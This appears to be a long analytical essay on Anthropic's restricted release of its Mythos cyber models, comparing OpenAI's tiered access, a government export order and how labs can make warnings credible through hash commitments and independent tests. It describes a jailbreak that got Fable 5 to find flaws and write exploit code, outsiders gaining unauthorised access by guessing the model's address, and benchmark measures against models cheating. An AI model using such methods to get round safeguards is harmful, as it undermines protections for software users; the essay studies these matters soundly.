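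The most direct test of the head start is how many flaws people had fixed by the time it ended. Anthropic counted 421 patched flaws in late August, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, though Garrity could find only 202 of them in Anthropic's public ledger. Even if all 421 were serious, they would be about 11% of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws Anthropic had estimated in May.

Companies that fix their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was because they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Partners with Mythos Preview had the same advantage. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic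 did not say in May how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws they had fixed, so outsiders cannot calculate their patch rate.

The shortage of people to write patches weakens Anthropic's argument, but it does not show that a general release would have been better. Another thousand users running Mythos Preview on the same open-source projects would have sent more reports to maintainers who were already overworked. A wider release would have helped most where the new users owned the code and employed people to fix it. This is a good reason to give many more companies access, but a much weaker reason to release the model to everyone.

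### Who had to wait

The twelve launch partners were all American, and most were among the world's largest technology companies. Smaller firms, most maintainers and nearly all foreign organisations had to wait for access.

For small firms, the model's cost was as much of an obstacle as the limits on who could use it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that high prices and changing rules made it nearly impossible for them to use the most advanced American models consistently. It cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in about a quarter of those incidents.

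However, small firms mostly run software that other people write. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, a dentist's office benefits by installing the update and would gain little from having the model itself. The firms with the most to lose were those that write their own software but are too small to interest Anthropic.

Security companies outside the programme complained instead that their competitors were in it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Even if an AI company used that power fairly, it could still give some security companies an advantage over others.

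One of Anthropic's several replies was that defenders could start with the models they had, since many public models "can already find large numbers of software vulnerabilities". Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, agreed. He told Axios that companies panicking about not having Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their code and find plenty to worry about. This is true, as AISLE and others had shown, so being excluded hurt defenders less than they feared. But the reply is awkward for Anthropic, because attackers could use the same public models.

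Anthropic also responded with funding. It had given $4 million to open-source security groups, along with free credits, and maintainers could apply for access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund on 21 August. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, though some grants will go towards automating repairs. Credits help maintainers who want a model to draft patches, but they do not pay anyone to review the patches. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $4 million in cash would employ 20 engineers for a year, and each would have to handle roughly one of November's open reports every working day.

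On 2 June, Anthropic also announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries. Many of the new members work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries, including India, Japan, Germany and Australia but none in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

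The expansion answered part of the complaint about other countries, eight weeks late, but it did little about how few defenders had access. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme then had about 200 members, which is one in a thousand even if only 200,000 needed the tools.

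### How outsiders got in on the first day

Limited access works only if it keeps other people out. The chat group got into Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group's members, who talked in a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address.

One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's report. The group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Two weeks later the group was still using the model but, according to the report, had not used it for cyberattacks.

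Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that the company had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems. This finding addresses concerns about Anthropic's own security, but it does not explain why people the company had never vetted could use a model it considered too dangerous for the public for two weeks.

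This breach seems to have caused no harm, but it counts against the policy. If hobbyists could get in with a contractor's access and a good guess, a foreign intelligence service presumably could too, and it would not tell a reporter. Anthropic monitored for harmful use, so it may have had no reason to flag a group that was only curious.

Theft of the model itself would have been worse, because Anthropic can cut off an intruder on a server but cannot recall a stolen copy. Platformer had warned on launch day that the programme concentrated risk as well as power, because the incentive to steal the model had just increased. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. That collection became more valuable to a thief as the backlog grew.

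### What OpenAI did instead

On 14 April 2026, a week before Sam Altman accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, his own company, OpenAI, offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The model was a version of an existing one that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security tasks, and it could also analyse compiled programs without their source code.

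OpenAI presented its approach as more open than Anthropic's. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using identity checks and what it called objective criteria. A week after Anthropic announced its hand-picked partners, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor right for anyone to decide centrally who may defend themselves. OpenAI's approach was more open, but less so than that statement suggests, because OpenAI still decided who met its criteria and kept its most permissive model for a select few.

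In late April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, shows how the levels of access worked. When someone asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in a popular web-programming tool, ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered a harmless substitute, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, also ran the exploit against a live website.

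OpenAI designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI had thus put GPT-5.5, a model with nearly the same underlying skill, on general sale within about two weeks of the Mythos announcement, and relied on safeguards to keep the public from using its dangerous capabilities.

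The two companies disagreed about whether such safeguards were good enough. OpenAI wrote on 14 April that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful models. On 22 May, when GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about four weeks, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for models as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic could argue that GPT-5.5 needed less protection because it was some months behind at writing exploits, but it did not do so in its May post, and the gap was not large.

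OpenAI's approach also withheld much less from ordinary users. Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public to prevent misuse of one ability, so the public also went without its skill at office work and research. OpenAI held back only the version that would do the risky work. In June, Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement.

### Fable 5 and the charge of inconsistency

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to Project Glasswing members. It replaced Mythos Preview and was about as good or somewhat better.

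Like Marcus, 9to5Google noticed the change of tone. Its article *Claude Mythos goes public in new Fable 5 model* said a model once too dangerous for the public was now "apparently" safe for general use.

Anthropic replied that the safeguards had changed. Separate AI systems called classifiers now checked each request, and when they detected one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

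The timing is harder to defend. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards good enough for general release. A week later, it announced that it had them. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so it must have been close to finishing when it wrote the 2 June post.

A better explanation is that Anthropic settled for less than it had described. It had wanted strong, precise safeguards that would stop attackers without getting in defenders' way, but the ones it released were strong and deliberately imprecise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 as blocked from cybersecurity tasks altogether. For those tasks, the public got Opus 4.8, which was already available.

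That mostly answers the charge of inconsistency, since the hacking ability Anthropic had warned about remained restricted. But Boaz Barak had suggested in April that Anthropic release a version that refused too much, and Fable 5 was such a version. Anthropic says it could not have built good enough classifiers two months earlier. If it could have, it withheld the model's other abilities for longer than safety required.

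### The government's order

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

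The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and Anthropic investor. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Many of the less capable models it tested could find the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. AISLE had used much the same argument against Anthropic in April. The argument was stronger in June because the question was whether one specific method had released a dangerous ability, and testing other models on the same task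 is a good way to answer that. As before, though, the company that ran the tests had the most to gain from the results.

The restrictions came off in stages:

- 22 June: OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while both of Anthropic's models were still blocked. The update scored 85.6% on CyberGym against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently.
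- 26 June: the government approved Mythos 5 for what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. These were American organisations. The same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.
- 30 June: the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes it as having evaluated "the diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users.
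- 1 July: Fable 5 returned worldwide.

To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear how any changes had addressed the government's concern about foreign nationals. Anthropic had described a fix for a jailbreak, but the order restricted people by nationality.

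The episode made the objection about other countries more serious. Anthropic had begun adding foreign hospitals and utilities on 2 June, and within two weeks a letter from Washington cut them off from its newest model. They could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the letter did not cover. But at the end of June, after some American partners had regained access to Mythos 5, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. Defenders abroad therefore depended on the judgement of both Anthropic and a foreign government.

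Anthropic complied but said the order was not the kind of oversight it had asked for. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer, because none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

### Three levels of access in October

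In August, Anthropic began offering business customers indirect access to Mythos 5. They could have it scan their own code and suggest patches, but could not prompt it directly. Anthropic reasoned that someone who receives only a patch has little chance to use the model for attacks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that replaced the original arrangement on 6 October. All three include Mythos models, from Mythos 5.1 onward.

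| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer because of high demand |
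| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every new application for that tier together with the US government.

This was the largest change since April for maintainers and small firms. An individual maintainer with a paid plan and a passport could now apply for a Mythos model and expect an answer in two days. A small testing company could qualify for exploit-writing if it had been registered for a year, employed two certified testers and had evidence of recent work. Six months after the announcement, Anthropic was choosing most users by published rules, much as OpenAI had proposed in April.

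Some of the original objections still apply. Anthropic sets the rules and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The head start over rivals had also ended by October, so most of these defenders got the model only after ordinary subscribers could buy GPT-6 Astra.

### If no catastrophe followed

Sceptics argue that Anthropic's warning was false because OpenAI sold a comparable model, GPT-5.5, to the public and no catastrophe followed.

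How much the absence of a catastrophe proves depends on how likely one was if the warning was true. Suppose an outsider initially gives the warning a 50% chance of being true. If a true warning meant a 90% chance of an obvious disaster within months, and a false one meant no chance, the outsider should lower that estimate to about 9% after those months pass quietly (0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.09). If a true warning meant only a 20% chance of disaster, the estimate should fall only to about 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.44).

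Anthropic's warning was closer to the milder version and concerned a release without strong safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had safeguards. Defenders had also fixed some of the worst flaws in browsers and other widely used products. A few months is also a short time for criminals to change their methods and for victims to notice. A quiet spring is therefore strong evidence only against commentators' predictions that hospitals and power grids would fail within weeks.

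The release of GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence against a different claim by Anthropic, that nobody's safeguards were good enough. If that were true, people should have been able to misuse GPT-5.5 on a serious scale. Supporters of the April decision similarly cannot credit Anthropic's restraint with preventing a disaster, because releasing a harmless model would not have caused one either.

Evidence of how criminals used comparable models would be more useful than knowing whether a catastrophe occurred, but public statements about this were vague. OpenAI wrote in April that attackers were "experimenting with novel AI-driven approaches". In OpenAI's May post, Manoj Nair of the security company Snyk said attackers were "already weaponizing frontier models". Neither statement included an example, and Snyk was announcing a partnership with OpenAI at the time.

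Garrity's low count of AI-discovered flaws used in attacks does not fill the gap, because it covers only flaws that became public, and a criminal who finds a zero-day with a model has good reason to keep it secret. Investigators of a break-in may see which flaw the intruder used, but often cannot tell whether a person or a model found it. Model developers are better placed to know because they can examine records of their customers' requests, but nobody keeps such records for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

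## How a lab can make a warning about its own model credible

Outsiders have two reasons to hesitate to believe an AI company's warning about its own model. The company cannot responsibly publish the most convincing proof, a working attack, before the flaw is fixed. It also benefits if people believe the warning.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and sellers. Their results apply fairly well to AI companies.

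### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed statements that a speaker gives up nothing to make and a listener cannot check, which economists now call cheap talk. They found that cheap talk can still inform people, but it conveys less information the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

Their standard example can be applied to AI. Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company wants people to believe the danger is 0.1 higher than it is. Listeners know this, so they discount any precise figure and believe only a rough claim. The company can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, but nothing finer. At exactly 0.3, it wants people to believe 0.4, which is equally far from the average of the low range (0.15)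 and the average of the high range (0.65), so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. If the company wants to overstate the danger by 0.25 or more, people learn nothing from what it says.

Anthropic's warning did not make clear how severe the harm would be. A model can be too dangerous to release because it would be a nuisance or because it would cause a catastrophe, and commentators decided for themselves which was meant. The numbers did not help much. On the day Anthropic announced that it had found thousands of flaws, Logan Graham told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands". The figures are compatible, because the first counts flaws found and the second counts flaws the model might find, but they would not have reassured anyone who already suspected exaggeration.

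An action can convince people who would doubt a statement, as Michael Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling*. In Spence's example, employers cannot see which applicants are able, and studying is harder for the less able ones. A degree can then identify able workers even if it taught them nothing, because the others would not find it worth the effort. To be credible, a signal has to be harder to send for people who would be faking it than for people who would not.

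Whether withholding a model passes this test depends on how much the company gains from being believed. Suppose a two-month delay costs a company $5 billion in sales, whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost it $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, so withholding one costs only $2 billion on balance. If public belief in the warning is worth $4 billion to the company, it will withhold a dangerous model and release a harmless one, and outsiders can trust the signal. If belief is worth $6 billion, the company will withhold the model in either case, and outsiders can't tell from its decision whether the model is dangerous.

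Nobody outside Anthropic could see the real figures in April. A shortage of computing power would have made the delay cheaper, and a coming share sale would have given Anthropic more to gain from being believed. Either would have weakened the signal, even if Anthropic was sincere. An auditor's estimate of the lost sales would have been more credible than Amodei's assurance that they were enormous.

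Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) examines claims that a seller can prove. If buyers know that a seller could prove its goods are excellent, they should take its silence as a bad sign. Under coordinated disclosure, a lab has a good reason to stay silent about unpatched flaws but not about totals that are harmless to publish, so Heidy Khlaaf's demand for evidence was hard to dismiss.

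### How much an independent test adds

Take the listener from earlier, who started at even odds and was 60% sure after a warning that Anthropic would issue 90% of the time if it was true and 60% of the time if it was hype. Now suppose an independent tester tries the model, with a test that succeeds 90% of the time if the warning is true and 10% of the time if it is hype. A success raises the listener's belief to 93%:

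(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

Without the warning, the same success would have raised the listener's belief from 50% to 90%, so the warning adds three percentage points to the final figure. After the warning, a failed test would cut belief from 60% to 14%. The test is persuasive partly because the company has so much to lose from a failed one.

The effect also depends on who is reporting. The table compares four kinds of source, starting from 60% each time and using invented probabilities.

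| Who reports on the model | Chance of a favourable report if the warning is true | Chance if it is hype | Belief after a favourable report | Belief after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner with early access | 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |
| Auditors the company hired | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| A government tester | 90% | 10% | 93% | 14% |
| A declared sceptic | 70% | 2% | 98% | 31% |

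Given these numbers, the company should want the tester least inclined to flatter it. Choosing a sceptic is also less risky than the company might fear, because people expect sceptics to be unimpressed.

The sums assume that each report is independent of the warning and of the other reports. Ten partners who attended the same briefing do not count as ten independent reports. A test also supports only the claim it tests, and AISI's April trial, the closest match to the government test in the table, covered weakly defended networks.

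### How Anthropic sealed its evidence

Carlini and colleagues tried to avoid the danger of publishing their evidence by keeping it secret and committing themselves to it with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. They used a version of SHA-3, a US government standard, that produces 56 characters.

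1. The team writes a report on a flaw, or an exploit for it.
2. They run the file through SHA-3 and publish the 56 characters, but keep the file secret.
3. They report the flaw to the maintainer and wait for a fix or the deadline.
4. They publish the file, and anyone can run it through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string from step 2.

On 7 April the team published 15 of these hashes, seven for written reports and eight for exploits or demonstrations. The hidden files concern web browsers, Linux, FreeBSD, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen, among other targets.

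A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that attackers cannot work out the file from the hash, and binding, meaning that Anthropic cannot swap in a different file later.

A hash hides a file's contents only if the file is hard to guess. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a SHA-3 hash, so an attacker would have to guess whole files and hash each one. A detailed report or a working exploit is far too long to guess. But a file containing one of a thousand obvious sentences would not be safe, because anyone could hash all thousand and see which one matched.

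Binding protects the public from Anthropic itself. A dishonest company could try to prepare two files with the same hash before publishing anything, then reveal whichever one suited it. With this version of SHA-3, finding such a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, or some 160 million years at a billion billion attempts per second. The team mention only the difficulty of working backwards from a hash and say binding holds "for similar reasons". They are right that it holds, but they don't discuss pairs prepared in advance.

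### The limits of a hash

A matching hash shows when Anthropic had a file, but the file could still contain nonsense or an exploit that does not work. None of the files is empty, a possibility the team raised. Anyone can check this, because an empty file always has the same well-known hash, and that hash is not among the 15.

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger that uses the same method for many more flaws. One entry, *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), records a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. When Anthropic opened the sealed file, it contained a one-line title and two high-severity ratings, but the fields for a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw were blank. The match proves that Anthropic had noted a flaw, but not that it had worked out how the flaw could do harm.

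A hash can stop a company from quietly changing a severity rating, though it cannot show that the rating is right. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the sealed file shows that Claude rated another wolfSSL flaw high. Anthropic's November dashboard lists the same flaw as low. The sealed file lets anyone see how far the rating fell without having to trust Anthropic's account of its first judgement.

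A hash also cannot identify which model found a flaw or how much a person helped. FreeBSD credited the discovery of its showcased flaw to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", which didn't specify the model. Carlini confirmed to flyingpenguin by email that he had used Mythos Preview. His email is ordinary testimony, and opening a sealed report would have added only a written statement from Anthropic.

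The biggest gap is that Anthropic picked the 15 files itself, so they don't show what the thousands of others are like. The company could have sealed its whole list in April and let an outsider choose entries at random for trusted reviewers to open in private. If a tenth of the entries were worthless, a random sample of 15 would include at least one of them 79% of the time, and a random sample of 50 more than 99% of the time.

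Anthropic also has to open every commitment, including the embarrassing ones. Otherwise, someone could use the same method to fake a prediction of ten coin tosses by sealing 1,024 envelopes, one for each possible result, and later opening only the right one. Anthropic guards against this in the ledger by promising never to remove a hash. Anthropic says an entry it withdraws stays on the list with its hash, its date and a label. For the April list, the safeguard was the promise to open all 15.

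### Whether Anthropic kept the April promise

On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, Carlini and colleagues' post still showed all 15 hashes and no opened files. Anthropic had promised to open each file within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw, so it had broken that promise only if it had reported one of the flaws before 4 March. For any flaw it had reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. It is unclear whether Anthropic opened any of the 15 files after 17 July, and its November dashboard does not show that it met the deadline for any of them.

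Anthropic looks late in releasing the file behind one of the hashes by a stricter standard. The team wrote on 7 April that a critical flaw behind one of the three cryptography hashes had become public that morning. In its May update, Anthropic said that software companies conventionally publish details about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes early, and that its own policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, does the same. The policy covers open-source software and closed software that the company has permission to test. On that timetable, Anthropic should have released the file around 22 May, but it still had not done so eight weeks later.

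Several published flaws resemble the hidden ones. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, its software for running virtual machines. That flaw looks much like the virtual-machine flaw on the April list. AWS says it affects only users who have switched on an optional feature. The flaw that became public on 7 April let attackers bypass checks on the certificates that websites and programs use to prove their identity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) describes such a bypass in the Botan library, but Claude rated that flaw high and the April post called the hidden one critical. A similar flaw in wolfSSL was rated critical, but its patch came out on 8 April, a day too late to match. Only revealing what was hashed would show which flaw Anthropic meant.

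Opening a ledger entry does not open an April hash, even when both concern the same flaw, because the ledger's hashes come from a longer version of SHA-3 and cover a standard record of each finding. Anthropic may think the ledger has replaced the April list. It could remove the doubt by publishing a short table that matches the 15 hashes to flaws, at least for flaws that maintainers have already fixed.

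The ledger does show how punctual Anthropic was with other flaws it reported in March. The dates in the table come from three Anthropic records: *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux* (2026), on a Linux flaw; the record of the wolfSSL flaw whose rating fell; and *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), on the wolfSSL certificate flaw.

| Flaw | Reported | Patched | Details published | Days from report to details | Sealed file |
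|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 23 March | 11 April | 17 August | 147 | Open |
| wolfSSL, rating lowered | 26 March | 24 June | 17 August | 144 | Open |
| wolfSSL, certificates | 26 March | 8 April | 2 June | 68 | Still withheld on 1 December |

Two of the three took longer than 135 days, one by 12 days and the other by nine. None of these flaws is known to be on the April list, so the delays don't prove that Anthropic broke that promise. The delays are also short, and publishing late harms nobody if the flaw has a patch. But a company that offers a deadline as a reason to trust it should meet the deadline or explain the delay. Anthropic does explain why it is holding back the sealed file on the certificate flaw, which mentions other flaws that are still secret. It published its analysis of the certificate flaw early, but nobody can check the hash until it releases the file.

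Anthropic warns on the dashboard that the ledger's commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the hashes. For example, it lists the Linux entry as committed on 24 March, but the sealed record includes its own creation time, 14 May, so Anthropic cannot have computed the hash before then. A commitment is proof only from the moment outsiders can see it. By that standard, the April hashes, which Anthropic published on the day of the announcement, are better than the ledger's.

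Outsiders have used the ledger to catch omissions. In June, VulnCheck noticed that the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had showcased was missing, and that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while listing only 27 fixed flaws. The FreeBSD flaw has since appeared on the dashboard.

### Other ways to back up a warning

Sealed reports are cheap, but they prove little and take months to open. A lab has other options.

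| Method | Cost to the company | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports | Almost nothing | Hours to publish, months to open | Low, because the company picks the files |
| Government testing | Staff time and early access | Weeks | High, though the tester depends on the company for access |
| Access for rivals or sceptics | Risk of leaks and of helping competitors | Weeks | Highest |
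| Partner testimony | Free or early access | Ready on launch day | Low |
| Audited counts | Auditors' fees | Months | Moderate if the company pays, higher if someone else does |
| Forecasts with dates | Nothing, unless they fail | Months or years | High once the date arrives, if the wording is exact |

Government testing is the best option for a company that needs credible results quickly. AISI published its first results within a week of the announcement, but it could do so only because Anthropic had given it access. A company that expects a bad result could refuse access or supply an older version. A legal right to test would prevent this. It would also make a favourable result more convincing, because people would know that the company could not have avoided the test.

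Sceptics would be the most persuasive testers, and Anthropic could have let them test the model without handing it over. A sceptic could name a target, watch Mythos Preview work on it on Anthropic's servers, and publish the result whatever it was. The two sides would agree beforehand on what counted as success and how much help the model could have. Daniel Stenberg's report on curl came closest to this, though someone else ran the model for him. The report was unflattering to Anthropic and probably did more than any endorsement to show that people with access were free to criticise.

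Giving rivals access is harder. OpenAI's engineers would be excellent judges, but they would also learn what a competitor's unreleased model could do. Sharing transcripts, the full records of a model's attempts, is a less risky compromise, and Anthropic did this with the developers of ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues describe how the developers had made cheating difficult. Each exploit is scored by a program, not by a person or another AI model. For the hardest levels, the program makes the exploit answer a challenge and repeats the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so a model cannot pass by reusing a memory address it happened to learn. The transcripts are also scanned for other forms of cheating. An outsider still has to trust that Anthropic tested the same model it had warned about.

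Even an audited count can mislead if it leaves out relevant cases. On Anthropic's dashboard, the outside firms agree exactly with Claude's severity rating for 88% of 1,868 flaws. But the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, so flaws that the firms rejected as false appear not to lower that figure. Someone other than Anthropic, such as a government agency or the Linux Foundation, could choose an auditor to start with every report the model produced and publish what happened to each. Anthropic would not have to name any unpatched software.

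Forecasts are easy to make, but an exact one exposes a company to embarrassment if it fails. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that "Mythos-level models" would be widely available within six to 12 months, but they did not define the term. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* remarked that some probably already were, and named GPT-5.5. If people can argue on the day of publication that a forecast has already come true, they will struggle to score it later. A better version would give a probability, a benchmark score and a date, for example a 70% chance that by 22 November another company's model on general sale would exploit at least 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Even an accurate forecast would mainly show that Anthropic understood the pace of its industry, and would be weaker evidence about how much harm such models do.

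A lab can sometimes support its warning with a demonstration that is safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain them without waiting for patches. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, and their concession is strong support for the result because it was their own work that had failed. However, the result came 16 weeks after the April warning, and it demonstrated skill at mathematics, which is different from the ability to break into a company's network.

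### GPT-2 and the cost of an early alarm

OpenAI, where Dario Amodei and Jack Clark then worked, announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had built and released a copy.

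This gave sceptics a precedent that they were still using seven years later. Its effect on trust is hard to measure, but the belief calculation shows how it could work. Someone who thought that AI companies issued warnings about only 20% of harmless models would have been 82% sure that a new warning was right (0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82). If the GPT-2 episode led that person to raise that estimate to 60%, the same warning would now leave them only 60% sure. A company that warns too early therefore makes later warnings less effective, including those of other companies.

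Calling GPT-2 a simple false alarm is a little unfair. OpenAI described its decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Its case for caution also rested on a guess about what people would do with fluent text, which nobody could test in advance. Anthropic's warning was about software flaws, which a maintainer can confirm or reject, so Anthropic was much better placed to prove its point.

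Amodei and Clark's history at OpenAI can support either side. They may have a habit of overestimating new models, or they may have been worried about the same thing for years, which would make it less likely that they invented the warning to help a share sale. Anthropic could help people decide by reviewing the April warning and listing what it got wrong. A company's next warning is somewhat more credible if it has a record of publicly checking its earlier ones.

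### Persuading rivals

Rivals need little of this apparatus. OpenAI could compare Mythos Preview's published scores with those of its own unreleased models, so it was probably well placed to judge whether such a model was plausible. But it had little to gain from publicly endorsing a competitor.

For this reason, rivals' actions are better evidence than their statements. Axios reported that OpenAI was already planning its own limited release when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If so, OpenAI had reached a similar view of the risk before it could see how the public would react to Anthropic's warning. But a company might also copy a restriction because it makes good advertising. Schneier on Security used the words "Not to be outdone" to introduce OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber.

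In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Altman could support an industry-wide slowdown and still think that Anthropic had used fear as marketing. Even in April he had accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, so his support for a slowdown does not show that he had withdrawn the accusation. It is also easier for a rival to support a general slowdown than to agree that Anthropic had the more dangerous model, because a slowdown would apply to everyone.

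Shared tests are probably the most useful thing a lab can offer its rivals. Staff from OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, and a company that helped build a benchmark can hardly dismiss it when a competitor does well. The company can also privately test its own models for the same problem.

### Persuading the public

Most people cannot judge an exploit, and few would think to check a hash, so they have to decide whom to trust. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said in June that Anthropic was sincere but unconvincing. Signalling theory suggests why a company can be both. Anthropic knows whether it is sincere, but the public sees only the warning, which an insincere company could also have issued.

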